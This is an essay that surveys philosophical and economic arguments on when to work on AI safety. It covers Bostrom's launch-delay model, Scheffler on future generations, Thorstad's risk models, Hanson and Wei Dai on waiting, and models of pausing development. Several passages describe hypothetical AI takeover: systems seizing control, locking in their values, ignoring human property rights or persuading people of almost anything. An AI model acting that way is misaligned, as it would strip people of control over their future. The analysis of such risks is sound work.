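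People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this with a curve from health economics on which 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, rather than 35 times. This lowers the highest acceptable risk only somewhat, to about 93 percent in the simplest model without discounting. Someone who thinks that seventy good years make a full life would want much longer delays. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are so often ill and lonely.

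Bostrom bases his practical advice on a more detailed model, in which the rate of progress in safety research varies. Before anyone has built a system capable of superintelligence, researchers have to study weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects very rapid progress in the first weeks and months and slower progress over the next year or so. A pause is therefore most useful after the system is ready but before its full release. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in most of his scenarios the pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, it is even better to speed up beforehand to reach the productive period sooner.

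The best launch date differs from person to person. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about 2.5 years for a 70-year-old with 15 years left and 14 years for a ten-year-old with 70 years left. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people would generally gain from an earlier launch, and adds that a society that prioritizes its worst-off members should hurry more. Parents and grandparents might still prefer to wait for the sake of the young, but he expects young people's concern for their elders to cancel this out.

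### Objections to the sum

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI. At 58, he is older than most of the people who would have to wait under Bostrom's argument, and he does not want the bargain.

Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people who exist now, and considers little besides the length and quality of their lives. Living people also care about other things, including whether humanity continues. Häggström suspects that if you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would not answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent, and would think the question was crazy. Replying that such people are confused about their real interests would be paternalistic,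 and Häggström thinks paternalism is inappropriate here.

A small concern for what happens later changes the answer a great deal. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year. Selfish people would launch after about 9 years, at a risk of 32 percent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16 percent. They can wait that much longer because life expectancy changes only slowly around the launch date that maximizes it.

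Häggström also points out that Bostrom does not discuss consent, which is a serious weakness in the comparison with surgery. A patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would affect everyone, including people who had refused. Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, not unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom's own point about age makes consent more important, because some people would be imposing a launch date that suits them on others whom it harms.

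Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a machine could give 3 percent of people 1,400 more years each by killing the other 97 percent. In a population of 8 billion, the 240 million survivors would live a total of 336 billion more years. Without the machine, the whole population would live a total of 320 billion more years. Under the simplest model, using the machine is therefore better, but almost anybody would call it mass murder. The gamble Bostrom describes is arguably worse, because it would probably kill everyone, whereas the machine leaves survivors who can have children.

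Bostrom has replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also thinks that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that adding up years of life cannot settle what is permissible. The calculations that support spending on safety have the same limit, since cost-benefit analysis without other constraints would also justify killing one person to save two. But unlike safety spending, which uses people's money, Bostrom's gamble would risk their lives.

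The promised benefit of 1,400 years is also much less certain than it sounds. Superintelligence might fail to cure ageing, or its owners might not share the cure. Medicine could make large advances without superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, ageing-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. In that case it might be best to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now living could expect to still be alive when it arrived.

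Bostrom leaves the view that counts future generations to later work, and says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. He also notes that nobody has the control over the date of superintelligence that his models assume. He warns that a pause could backfire if it came too early and discredited later warnings, moved the work to less careful countries or the military, or became a permanent ban. These caveats do not reassure Häggström, who thinks that setting aside the strongest reasons for caution was itself a choice and fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's conclusion literally.

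Even someone who accepts Bostrom's whole argument has little reason to neglect safety research. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and extra research makes it fall by 10 percent a year instead of 5. The best time to launch would hardly change, but the risk at launch would drop from 32 percent to 19 percent, and life expectancy would rise from about 774 years to 910. On these assumptions, people who want superintelligence soon have more to gain from safety research than people who expect to die of old age whatever happens.

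## What reason remains if it comes after everyone now alive has died?

Suppose that AI will kill everyone on Earth in 2226. A baby born this year will be long dead by then, and the baby's grandchildren probably will be too. Preventing the catastrophe would not save the life of anyone alive today, and anyone who accepts pure time preference will also give the harm less weight simply because it happens later. The remaining reasons to act come from what living people care about beyond their own lifetimes and what they owe to the people who come later.

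### Scheffler's two thought experiments

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argued that people depend on later generations more than they realise. By "afterlife" he means other people living on after we die.

In Scheffler's first thought experiment, you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects that few people would be indifferent to this just because they would not live to see it. A cancer researcher might well stop work, since a cure could be decades away and most of its value lies in the people it would save over a long period. Plans for new buildings, political reforms and children would suffer too. Yet the same researcher works happily today, knowing that she may die before anyone finds a cure, because her work still has a point as long as other people survive to benefit from it.

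The asteroid also kills the people she loves, and that alone would horrify her. Scheffler removes this complication with a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but the last people grow old and humanity ends with them. Scheffler finds the apathy and despair that James imagined plausible. He thinks people would still want relief from severe pain, and that friendship would probably still matter. But he expects they would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, perhaps even reading novels and eating good meals.

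Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and governments do not treat this as a crisis. Scheffler's infertile world differs only in that no new people are born. He concludes that, in one respect, the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival, because we rely on it to give our present activities their point. He thinks this gives us a reason to protect later generations that is not a burdensome duty.

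### Replies to Scheffler

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, argues that the comparison between our own deaths and the end of future generations is fallacious. In the paper's example, someone crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples is no disaster while the oranges remain, but losing the oranges as well is fatal. That does not make oranges more valuable than apples, because the traveller could have lost them in the opposite order. Similarly, the end of future generations may seem so terrible partly because we are already going to die.

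Mark Johnston, who reviewed Scheffler's published lectures, *Death and the Afterlife*, in *Boston Review*, proposes a fairer test. Everyone you care about is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. You can free them, but if you do, humanity will end after they have died natural deaths. Plenty of people would free them. These replies undermine Scheffler's ranking, but he could give it up and still hold that the living would lose something important if humanity were about to end.

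Other critics doubt that people ought to react as Scheffler predicts. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Susan Wolf thinks people should eventually "snap out of it", since they could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help one another. In *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad*, Timmerman describes an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition, where it will melt by dawn and nobody may photograph it. If she learns halfway through that humanity is infertile, the guests will still enjoy the sculpture as much as she expected, so it is hard to see why it should matter less. Timmerman thinks that most people's careers and hobbies aim to affect people who already exist, and that people could replace many of the projects they lost.

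Johnston also warns against making the dependence too strong. Suppose people could live valuable lives only if later people did too. The last generation's lives would then lack value, and so would their parents', and so on back to the first humans. Humanity will end eventually, so no human life would ever have value. Johnston calls this a Ponzi scheme. He is not sure Scheffler would accept the premise, but thinks it is hard to avoid on Scheffler's view. At most, then, some of the value of our lives can depend on later people.

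### When the end is two centuries away

In Scheffler's cases, the end comes very soon. He contrasts them with a scene in the film *Annie Hall*, where nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if it were due soon after his death. To keep their equanimity, people need humanity to last for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after they die, but they don't need it to last forever. Scheffler suspects that billions of years are too long for us to fit into everyday judgements.

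People can imagine two hundred years, so that explanation does not apply to a catastrophe in 2226. But most of our projects would still be largely worthwhile if humanity ended then. A cure for cancer discovered in 2060 would save lives for 166 years before then. Johnston observes that each person's self-regarding reason to want humanity to survive may extend only a few generations, and 2226 is about seven generations away. The value of our present activities therefore gives us little reason to prevent a catastrophe in that year.

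People who are attached to things they want to last have a better reason. Someone who loves a language, a religion or a musical tradition may want it to survive well beyond 2226. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, explain that Scheffler's 2018 sequel relies heavily on such attachments, above all on love of humanity itself. They compare these reasons to the non-moral reasons rich people might have to end global poverty, which are real but trivial beside how bad poverty is. They do credit Scheffler's approach with one advantage, that it works even if nobody can solve the puzzles about possible people that moral theories face.

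The philosopher Hilary Greaves raises a different worry in her review of *Why Worry About Future Generations?* Telling people that they already love humanity may motivate them, but someone who does not love it can still ask why they should. For that person, a reason to act has to come from the interests of people alive in 2226 or later.

### Killing people and preventing people from existing

The catastrophe would kill everyone alive in 2226, perhaps 10 billion people, and prevent anyone from being born afterwards. Parfit separated these two losses by comparing a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with a war that kills everyone. If we count only deaths, the second war is about 1 percent worse. Parfit thought it many times worse, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild, while the second would deprive humanity of its whole future. The infertile world involves only the loss of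 future people, since nobody is killed and the only people who miss out on life are those who never exist.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Never being born is not bad for anyone, because nobody misses out, so the empty centuries after 2226 do not count against the catastrophe. The 10 billion deaths seem different, since the victims will be real people. Views that count only people who exist now ignore these deaths too, but that is hard to accept. In Parfit's example, someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it injures a child many years later. The fact that the child did not yet exist does not excuse leaving the glass there.

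Some people who reject person-affecting views also deny that a longer human history is better. James Lenman argues that humanity will die out eventually, so from an impersonal standpoint it makes no difference whether this happens sooner or later. *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts* (2004) endorses this argument. One could object that the timing of a person's death matters even though death is inevitable. But a person who dies early loses something, and it is less clear who would lose if humanity died out early. Lenman still thinks each generation has reasons of its own to want extinction to come later.

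### The non-identity problem

Even the deaths in 2226 are difficult for a person-affecting view, because of the non-identity problem. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies alter who meets whom and when they have children, and over time this changes the identity of everyone who is born. Parfit asked how many people could truthfully say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways or cars.

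Suppose governments can fund a huge AI safety programme in 2027 that would prevent the catastrophe. Whether they fund it or refuse, nobody alive in 2226 would have existed had they chosen otherwise. If they refuse, 10 billion people will die that year. Assume that those people's lives, though cut short, are still worth living. Refusing is not worse for them, because they would never have existed if governments had funded the programme. Nor is it worse for the people who would have lived instead, because those people never exist. On a strict person-affecting view, refusing is therefore worse for nobody.

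Few philosophers are content with that conclusion. Parfit gave up the idea that a bad choice must be bad for someone. He argued that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would otherwise have lived. Hiller makes the related point that we do not think it a tragedy if one set of future people replaces another that is just as large and well off. It matters whether AI kills the 10 billion people alive in 2226, even though it does not matter which people they are.

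Another response is that whoever left the glass violated the rights of the child it cut, even if leaving it there changed who was born. This is a strong objection to a company that builds something likely to kill people in 2226, but a weaker one to a government that declines to pay for research, since failing to protect someone does not always violate their rights. Parfit's principle covers both cases, and it gives us a reason to prevent the deaths without assuming that creating more people is good.

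### The longtermist argument

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. In 2021 Greaves and William MacAskill defended a strong version, arguing that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future.

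The argument starts from the claim that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they live. If humanity avoids early extinction, future people could greatly outnumber those alive today. In her review of Scheffler, Greaves gives 10 quadrillion (10^16) future people as a fairly conservative estimate. On that estimate, raising the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001 percent would mean a billion fewer lives in expectation, which she compares to killing a tenth of the population over the next century. Unlike the argument about the deaths in 2226, the argument about extinction must assume that it is good for more people to exist.

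### Thorstad's result

One might expect the longtermist argument to become stronger as the risk of extinction rises. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows that in a simple model it does not. The model, which he takes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century, so the expected value of the future is:

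v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, leaving later risks unchanged. This raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. If humanity does survive, it gets the value of this century plus the value of the future after it:

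v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

Multiplying the extra chance of survival by what survival is worth gives the value of the action:

f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving the risk is worth the same amount whether the risk is high or low. When the risk is high, halving it is more likely to save humanity, but humanity can then expect a shorter future. Halving a 20 percent risk is worth half a century of human life, the same as halving a 2 percent risk.

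This is far less than the longtermist argument implied, but f × v can still be large. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, a century contains a trillion years of life, so a research programme that removes 1 percent of this century's risk is worth 10 billion years of life. If the risk is 0.1 percent and we count only the 8 billion people now alive, with 40 years left each, the same programme saves about 3 million years. So even on Thorstad's model, anyone who thinks it is good for more people to exist has a much stronger reason to fund the programme. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of his paper, accepts that reducing extinction risk may be quite valuable and denies only that its value is astronomical.

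The model also applies to an action that cuts the risk in the third century from now, which begins in 2226. Humanity must first survive the two centuries before it, so the value of the action is f × v × (1 − r)². With a 20 percent risk each century, that is 64 percent of the value of the same cut in the first century.

The later paper also allows for each century to be worth more than the last, perhaps because more people are alive or they live better. If the value rises by the same amount each century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 20 percent, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2 percent. On this assumption, someone who thinks extinction is likely has less reason to work on preventing it than someone who thinks it is unlikely.

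### High risk now, low risk later

Longtermists can reply that the risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent technology powerful enough to destroy them, and that those that survive become much safer. If that is right, humanity will have a very long future if it gets through the dangerous period.

*High risk, low reward* calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20 percent a century during the time of perils:

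| Length of the time of perils | 1% risk per century afterwards | 0.1% risk per century afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 centuries | 16 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 centuries | 8.3 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 centuries | 0.4 centuries |

The time of perils must be short and the later risk very low. Someone with a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and a long life ahead if they survive, should try hard to stay safe. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

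Reducing a danger can be valuable even if the danger begins after everyone now alive has died. Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent in every century except the third, when AI raises it to 20 percent. Cutting that risk by a tenth is then worth about 20 centuries of human life. The delay barely matters, provided that something we do today will reduce the risk in 2226.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far, because technology created the danger and future technology will be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks their account lacks detail. He also argues that even if every country united, reducing extinction risk would become at most 20 times as important for a country with 5 percent of the world's people.

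Leopold Aschenbrenner expects people to spend more on safety as they grow richer, until the risk falls, because extra consumption does them less good and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that this model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas the risk from AI comes mainly from advances in technology. The model also assumes that societies will spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others. Space colonies would protect humanity from asteroids, but a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably defeat a few settlers on Mars as well.

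These are good reasons not to assume that the time of perils will be short. But Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI itself could end that period, for example by giving one entity enough control to manage the other risks. Much of the risk from AI may also come from the transition to it. Once people have built superintelligent systems that they can control, those systems might protect people from dangerous ones. Alternatively, every new generation of systems might bring the danger back.

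Someone unsure whether the risk will fall can average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the time of perils will last two centuries and the risk will then drop to 0.1 percent per century. Otherwise, the risk will stay at 20 percent per century forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay constant. The value comes back down to f × v only if Thorstad's doubts about such a drop are close to certainty.

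### Will the effect last?

An action taken now can prevent a catastrophe in 2226 only if its effects last until then. The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines this problem of persistence in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. In his models, someone tries to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Each year, there is some chance of an event that makes the attempt irrelevant. A later disaster might destroy what the attempt protected, or other people might have brought about the same improvement anyway.

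If the chance of such an event is 1 percent a year, the probability that the action still makes a difference after t years is 0.99^t, which is 13 percent after 200 years. The table shows the share of the expected effect that remains at different rates.

| Yearly loss | After 15 years | After 50 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 1% | 86% | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 46% | 8% | 0.004% |

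A death in 2226 may be just as bad as a death today, but we may be much less able to prevent it. The arithmetic is the same as for a discount rate, though the reason is different. If our ability to prevent deaths falls by 1 percent for each year we look ahead, the action that was worth 20 centuries of human life is worth 2.7 centuries.

Most work on AI safety would probably lose its effect before a catastrophe that distant. Engineers replace the systems it was designed for, and governments abandon treaties or stop enforcing them. Knowledge lasts longer, but other people might have discovered it anyway. If researchers solve a safety problem in 2030 that others would have solved in 2060, their work helps in 2226 only if a thirty-year head start still matters then.

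Tarsney thinks the case for longtermism is robust for someone willing to maximise expected value whatever the odds. But on some plausible views of the world, that case depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits, which many people are reluctant to act on.

Some effects last because they become locked in. Extinction is the clearest example, since nobody would be left to reverse it. An AI system that controlled the world and stopped anyone from changing its goals could also lock in its values, good or bad, for a very long time. In Thorstad's model with a constant risk of 20 percent per century, an action that cuts the risk by a tenth in every century is worth about 56 percent of a century of human life, compared with 10 percent if it cuts the risk only in this century.

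Lock-in can also make a distant catastrophe urgent. Suppose that in 2040 people hand control to AI systems and cannot take it back, and that the systems keep humanity alive until 2226 before killing everyone. The deaths are two centuries away, but work done in 2026 to prevent them has to keep its effect for only 14 years, until the handover. If that effect shrank by 1 percent a year, 87 percent of it would remain in 2040. If people could instead still prevent the catastrophe in 2220, anyone hoping to help from 2026 would need to do something that would last nearly two centuries and that nobody else would do in the meantime.

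## Is it better to wait until the danger is clearer?

A person can agree that an AI catastrophe would be terrible whenever it came and still think that most work to prevent it should wait. The economist Robin Hanson has argued this for more than a decade. He expects AI to become a large part of the world and eventually to deserve a good deal of effort. But in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says people should usually wait until a technology exists in some substantial form before trying to solve its problems. Anyone who wants to start earlier has to explain why AI is an exception.

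### Hanson's case for waiting

One of Hanson's reasons for waiting is that savings grow, so people who wait can pay for more work. They will also know more about the problem. Hanson asks us to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of preventing nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have done nothing useful, even by founding a field of nuclear studies. To learn how a nuclear power station might fail, engineers start from a design and ask what happens if a particular pipe bursts, and nobody can do that for a machine that hasn't been designed.

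Hanson made the same argument in 2023, using the year 1500 as his example. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply that quotes him at length, argues that we, unlike people in 1500, face a likely threat to our survival within a decade or two. If that is right, the comparison fails because the threat is so near, however little we know about future AI.

Hanson also expects problems to appear while they are still small. Cars crash often and kill a few people at a time, so engineers can study real crashes. In his June 2022 Overcoming Bias post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he gives the example of a taxi firm that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stops sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm soon notices and replaces it. An AI running an army could do much more damage before its government cut off its supplies, but human generals have staged coups too. In a 2017 post on the same blog,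 Hanson points out that firms and nations are already more powerful than any individual, and in a sense smarter. None has destroyed the world, and law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them under control.

Hanson allows one main exception to waiting, which he and others call "foom". In this scenario, a small team greatly improves its AI, the improved AI quickly finds more improvements, and within hours or months it is more powerful than the rest of the world combined. People would have no small failures to learn from beforehand and could do nothing afterwards. Early work would then make sense, but Hanson thinks the scenario is unlikely because most innovation comes in small steps. For example, locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and in every academic field the most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations.

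How soon AI might arrive depends partly on the size of the steps by which it progresses. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it needs a single discovery that could come at any time, there is a 0.5 percent chance that it arrives next year and about a 5 percent chance within a decade. Hanson agrees that these odds would justify doing something now. If it needs thousands of small advances, it might take 180 years or 220, but it will almost certainly not arrive in the next ten.

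Progress in small steps makes the date of human-level AI easier to predict, but that date could still be soon. In 2019 Hanson thought it was at least a century away, and most of his case for waiting depended on that. He said people should start building a research field when the time it takes roughly equals the time until they need it. If there is an even chance of AGI by the late 2050s, as the LEAP experts' answers imply, a field that takes thirty years to mature should be starting now. If we use Ord's median date of 2038 instead, it should have started around 2008.

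Hanson suggested watching for signs that AI is getting close, such as a change in how fast American jobs are being automated. He studied ratings of about 800 occupations and found that the features that predict automation had hardly changed in twenty years. But AI could become dangerous before it replaces many workers. Nageswaran (2026), in *Do humans know when to stop?*, reports an argument from the Financial Times that a hacking system needs only a reasonable chance of success, perhaps one in two, whereas an AI that replaces a worker has to be right nearly every time. An AI that succeeds half the time will almost certainly break in at least once in ten independent attempts, but it has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten steps of a job right in a row.

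Even when it is too early to work on a problem, Hanson thinks a few people should keep asking whether it is time to start. For AI, he suggested between a dozen and a hundred people. He worries more about the many thousands of enthusiasts who talk about AI risk. He says people have been announcing the age of space colonies for fifty years, and the public has learned to ignore them. Early alarms about AI could similarly make people slow to believe a true one. This is a good argument against predicting disaster next year on weak evidence, but it hardly applies to research done without publicity.

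### Wei Dai's replies

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who designed an early digital currency, replied to Hanson's 2017 post with *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. Dai argued that early work could be urgent even if no single AI ever leaps ahead of the rest.

One of his reasons is that control is hard to add late. An AI that reliably shares human values has to meet an extra requirement, which probably makes it more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level AIs don't meet it, safer ones may never catch up in the market. Another commenter replied that companies will build in a fair amount of control anyway, because a completely uncontrollable AI is no use to anyone. The same commenter thought that giving an AI human values was probably much more difficult, so market pressure may lead companies to solve only the easier part of the problem.

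Dai also described ways gradual progress could end badly. AI systems could come to control most of the economy over a period that seems long to them but short to us. They might not respect human property rights once they were far more capable than people. Even if they did, they might be able to talk people into almost anything. These possibilities weaken Hanson's claim that foom is the main reason for concern, but they do not show that work must start decades ahead, since a gradual takeover might leave time to respond.

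Hanson and Dai disagreed most directly about whether money can make up for lost time. Hanson said that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, and that AI safety did not look like an exception. Dai thought the safest methods might depend on hard philosophical problems that could take a century to solve even if people started at once. If so, starting only after a clear warning, with ten years left, would be hopeless. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected concrete work on real systems to achieve more. Dai asked why people could not do both.

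Other commenters sided with Dai on time. One argued that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have discovered general relativity fifty times as fast. Another guessed that in software:

output = time × log(number of programmers)

Under that formula, ten programmers working for ten years produce 10 units of output (using base-10 logarithms). Producing the same amount in one year would take 10 billion programmers, more than the world's population. But the commenter noted that some problems need only one breakthrough, which any of several small teams might make. If fifty teams each have an independent 5 percent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 percent. A late rush of money would help a great deal with such problems, but very little with a long chain of discoveries that each depend on the last.

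Dai's strongest point is that people cannot save researchers as they save money. A researcher who does something else this year does not produce an extra researcher in 2040. A funder can save, but Dai expected plenty of money to arrive once the danger was obvious, and qualified people to remain scarce. An extra dollar might therefore buy less later, even after earning interest. Hanson answered that there is nothing to debate unless somebody can move a resource, whether money or talent. That is true, but it does not restore his argument that resources grow if people leave them unspent.

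Hanson might still have been right to wait if human-level AI was very far away. He said it was not "remotely close". Christiano had estimated a 15 percent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35 percent chance within twenty. Hanson called these predictions crazy and offered to bet against them. Dai admitted that he knew of no really good argument that such AI would arrive in the next few decades. The evidence for early dates is much stronger now, and progress since then has weakened Hanson's case more than Dai's.

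One commenter argued that today's money should go to preparing for a sudden leap, because money that arrives later will come too late to help with that. The argument assumes that a sudden leap and gradual progress are equally likely, and that gradual progress would attract ten times as much money once people saw the danger. This advice is compatible with Hanson's view that gradual progress will mostly produce its own warnings.

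### How likely does a timely warning have to be?

Suppose a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real and would cost 1,000 if it is. We can pay 20 now to halve the loss. The expected total cost is then 20 + 10% × 500, or 70. Doing nothing would cost 100 on average.

We could instead wait for a warning. If the danger is real and the warning comes in time, we pay 40 and halve the loss, for a total of 540. If the danger is real and no warning comes in time, we lose the full 1,000. If the danger is not real, we pay nothing. Let q be the chance of a timely warning when the danger is real. The expected total from waiting is:

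10% × [q × 540 + (1 − q) × 1,000] = 100 − 46q

Waiting has an average cost below 70, which makes it better than acting now, only if q, the chance of a timely warning, is above about 65 percent. If a warning is guaranteed, waiting costs 54 on average and is clearly better, even though late action costs twice as much, because nine times out of ten it isn't needed. If the chance of a timely warning is 50 percent, waiting costs 77 on average and is worse.

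The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Waiting wins if a timely warning is more likely than |
|---|---|
| As above | 65% |
| Danger is 5% likely | 22% |
| Danger is 20% likely | 87% |
| Late action costs 10 instead of 40 | 61% |
| Late action prevents 80% of the loss | 39% |
| Late action prevents 40% of the loss | 83% |

Hanson's point about compound interest adds little to his case here, because making late action cheaper hardly matters. His point about knowledge matters much more. If later people can prevent 80 percent of the loss because they understand the systems, waiting is right even if the chance of a timely warning is below 50 percent. If Dai is right that control is hard to add late, the warning has to be much more reliable for waiting to be right. Waiting is always better when the danger is at most 4 percent likely, because acting now is then not worth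 its cost, and it is never better when the danger is at least 50 percent likely.

A warning is useful only if people act on it. If there is an 80 percent chance that the signs appear in time, and an 80 percent chance that governments and companies then respond, q is 64 percent and waiting is slightly worse than acting now. False alarms also weaken the case for waiting. If there is a 10 percent chance of paying the 40 when there was no danger, q has to be above 73 percent for waiting to be better.

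Watching for the danger can be better than either acting at once or waiting without monitoring. Suppose that spending 2 on monitoring raises the chance of a timely warning from 50 to 80 percent. The expected total then falls to about 65, lower than with either alternative. This supports Hanson's small group of watchers, if they can detect the danger.

If Ord is right that the date of transformative AI will stay uncertain until it is very near, waiting may not make the danger much clearer. On his forecast, if it has not arrived five years from now and people have learned nothing else, they will be nearly as unsure as they are today, with a 38 percent chance that it comes in the following seven years.

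### Keeping the money and keeping the power to stop

Economists call the worth of keeping a choice open its option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's 1974 paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed how it should affect decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Suppose a dam will gain 60 if the valley it floods matters little and lose 40 if the valley is precious. If both are equally likely, building now is worth 10 on average. A year's study would settle the question but cost 3 in lost electricity. A planner who waits for the study will build only if the news is good, so waiting is worth 27 on average. Waiting keeps the choice open because the planner can still build later, whereas building the dam is irreversible.

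Claude Henry, another economist, reached a similar result in the same year. He showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible projects too often.

Hanson applies this reasoning to money. A funder who spends $1 million on safety research cannot get it back, so waiting keeps the money available for a better use. But losing control of an AI would also be irreversible, and a vastly larger loss, whereas delaying the technology would leave people able to stop it.

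Waiting to spend money and waiting to build AI often conflict, because companies keep building AI while funders save. To keep both options open, people would have to save the money and slow the technology. Slowing it would also do permanent harm, since some people would die waiting for cures that AI might have found, as Bostrom stresses.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that raises productivity but may do great harm, and society learns over time whether it will. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the harm would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. People would have more to gain from the technology, but they would also lose more if it went wrong after they had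 come to depend on it.

Waiting does not reveal everything, though. Some dangers appear only when people use a technology on a larger scale, and some side effects take time to appear at any scale. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. A company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company's interests favour risk because it captures more of the gains than society does or suffers less of the harm, and it may also know more than the regulator.

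One paper shows that a regulator can do well by capping how far the technology may advance in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, and raises it faster or slower as new evidence arrives. No other policy has a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company has learned and however strongly it leans towards risk. This is because a company that likes risk probably has a good reason if it chooses to go slower than the cap, and society gains from its caution. The cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would still want to follow later, whatever the company had done in the meantime.

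The model does not determine where the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. That is a fair point in Hanson's favour, since stopping AI in 2023 to learn about its dangers would have meant missing much of what people have since learned from it.

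### When safety research should come first

A pause in AI development is useful only if researchers achieve something during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, better models and safety research. The main figures come from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from an automated coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75 percent chance along the way of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of control over AI. If the company stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up, so the model allows the company 12 months of delay.

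Pausing has a benefit and a cost:

value of a month's pause = (m × A) − w

Here A is the danger still ahead, m is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger of running the current model for another month. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard, the sum of monthly risks. A cumulative hazard of A means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−A), so the 75 percent risk corresponds to an A of 1.386. At the start, m is 0.086 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause lowers the hazard by about 0.117. By month 16, the current model is dangerous and less danger lies ahead, so a pause with the usual amount of safety research adds to the risk.

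Gan set m to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgments, that a year's pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If the company also moves the computing power it was using to improve its models into safety research during the pause, the chance falls to 15 percent.

Hanson claims that later people will understand the systems better. In this model, that could mean either that safety research becomes more productive as AI systems improve or that early findings stop applying to later systems. Gan tests both possibilities, with a 12-month pause in every case.

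| Change over the course of development | Best month to start the pause | Risk if it starts at once | Risk if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Research becomes three times as productive | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Half of early knowledge is lost | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Both | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

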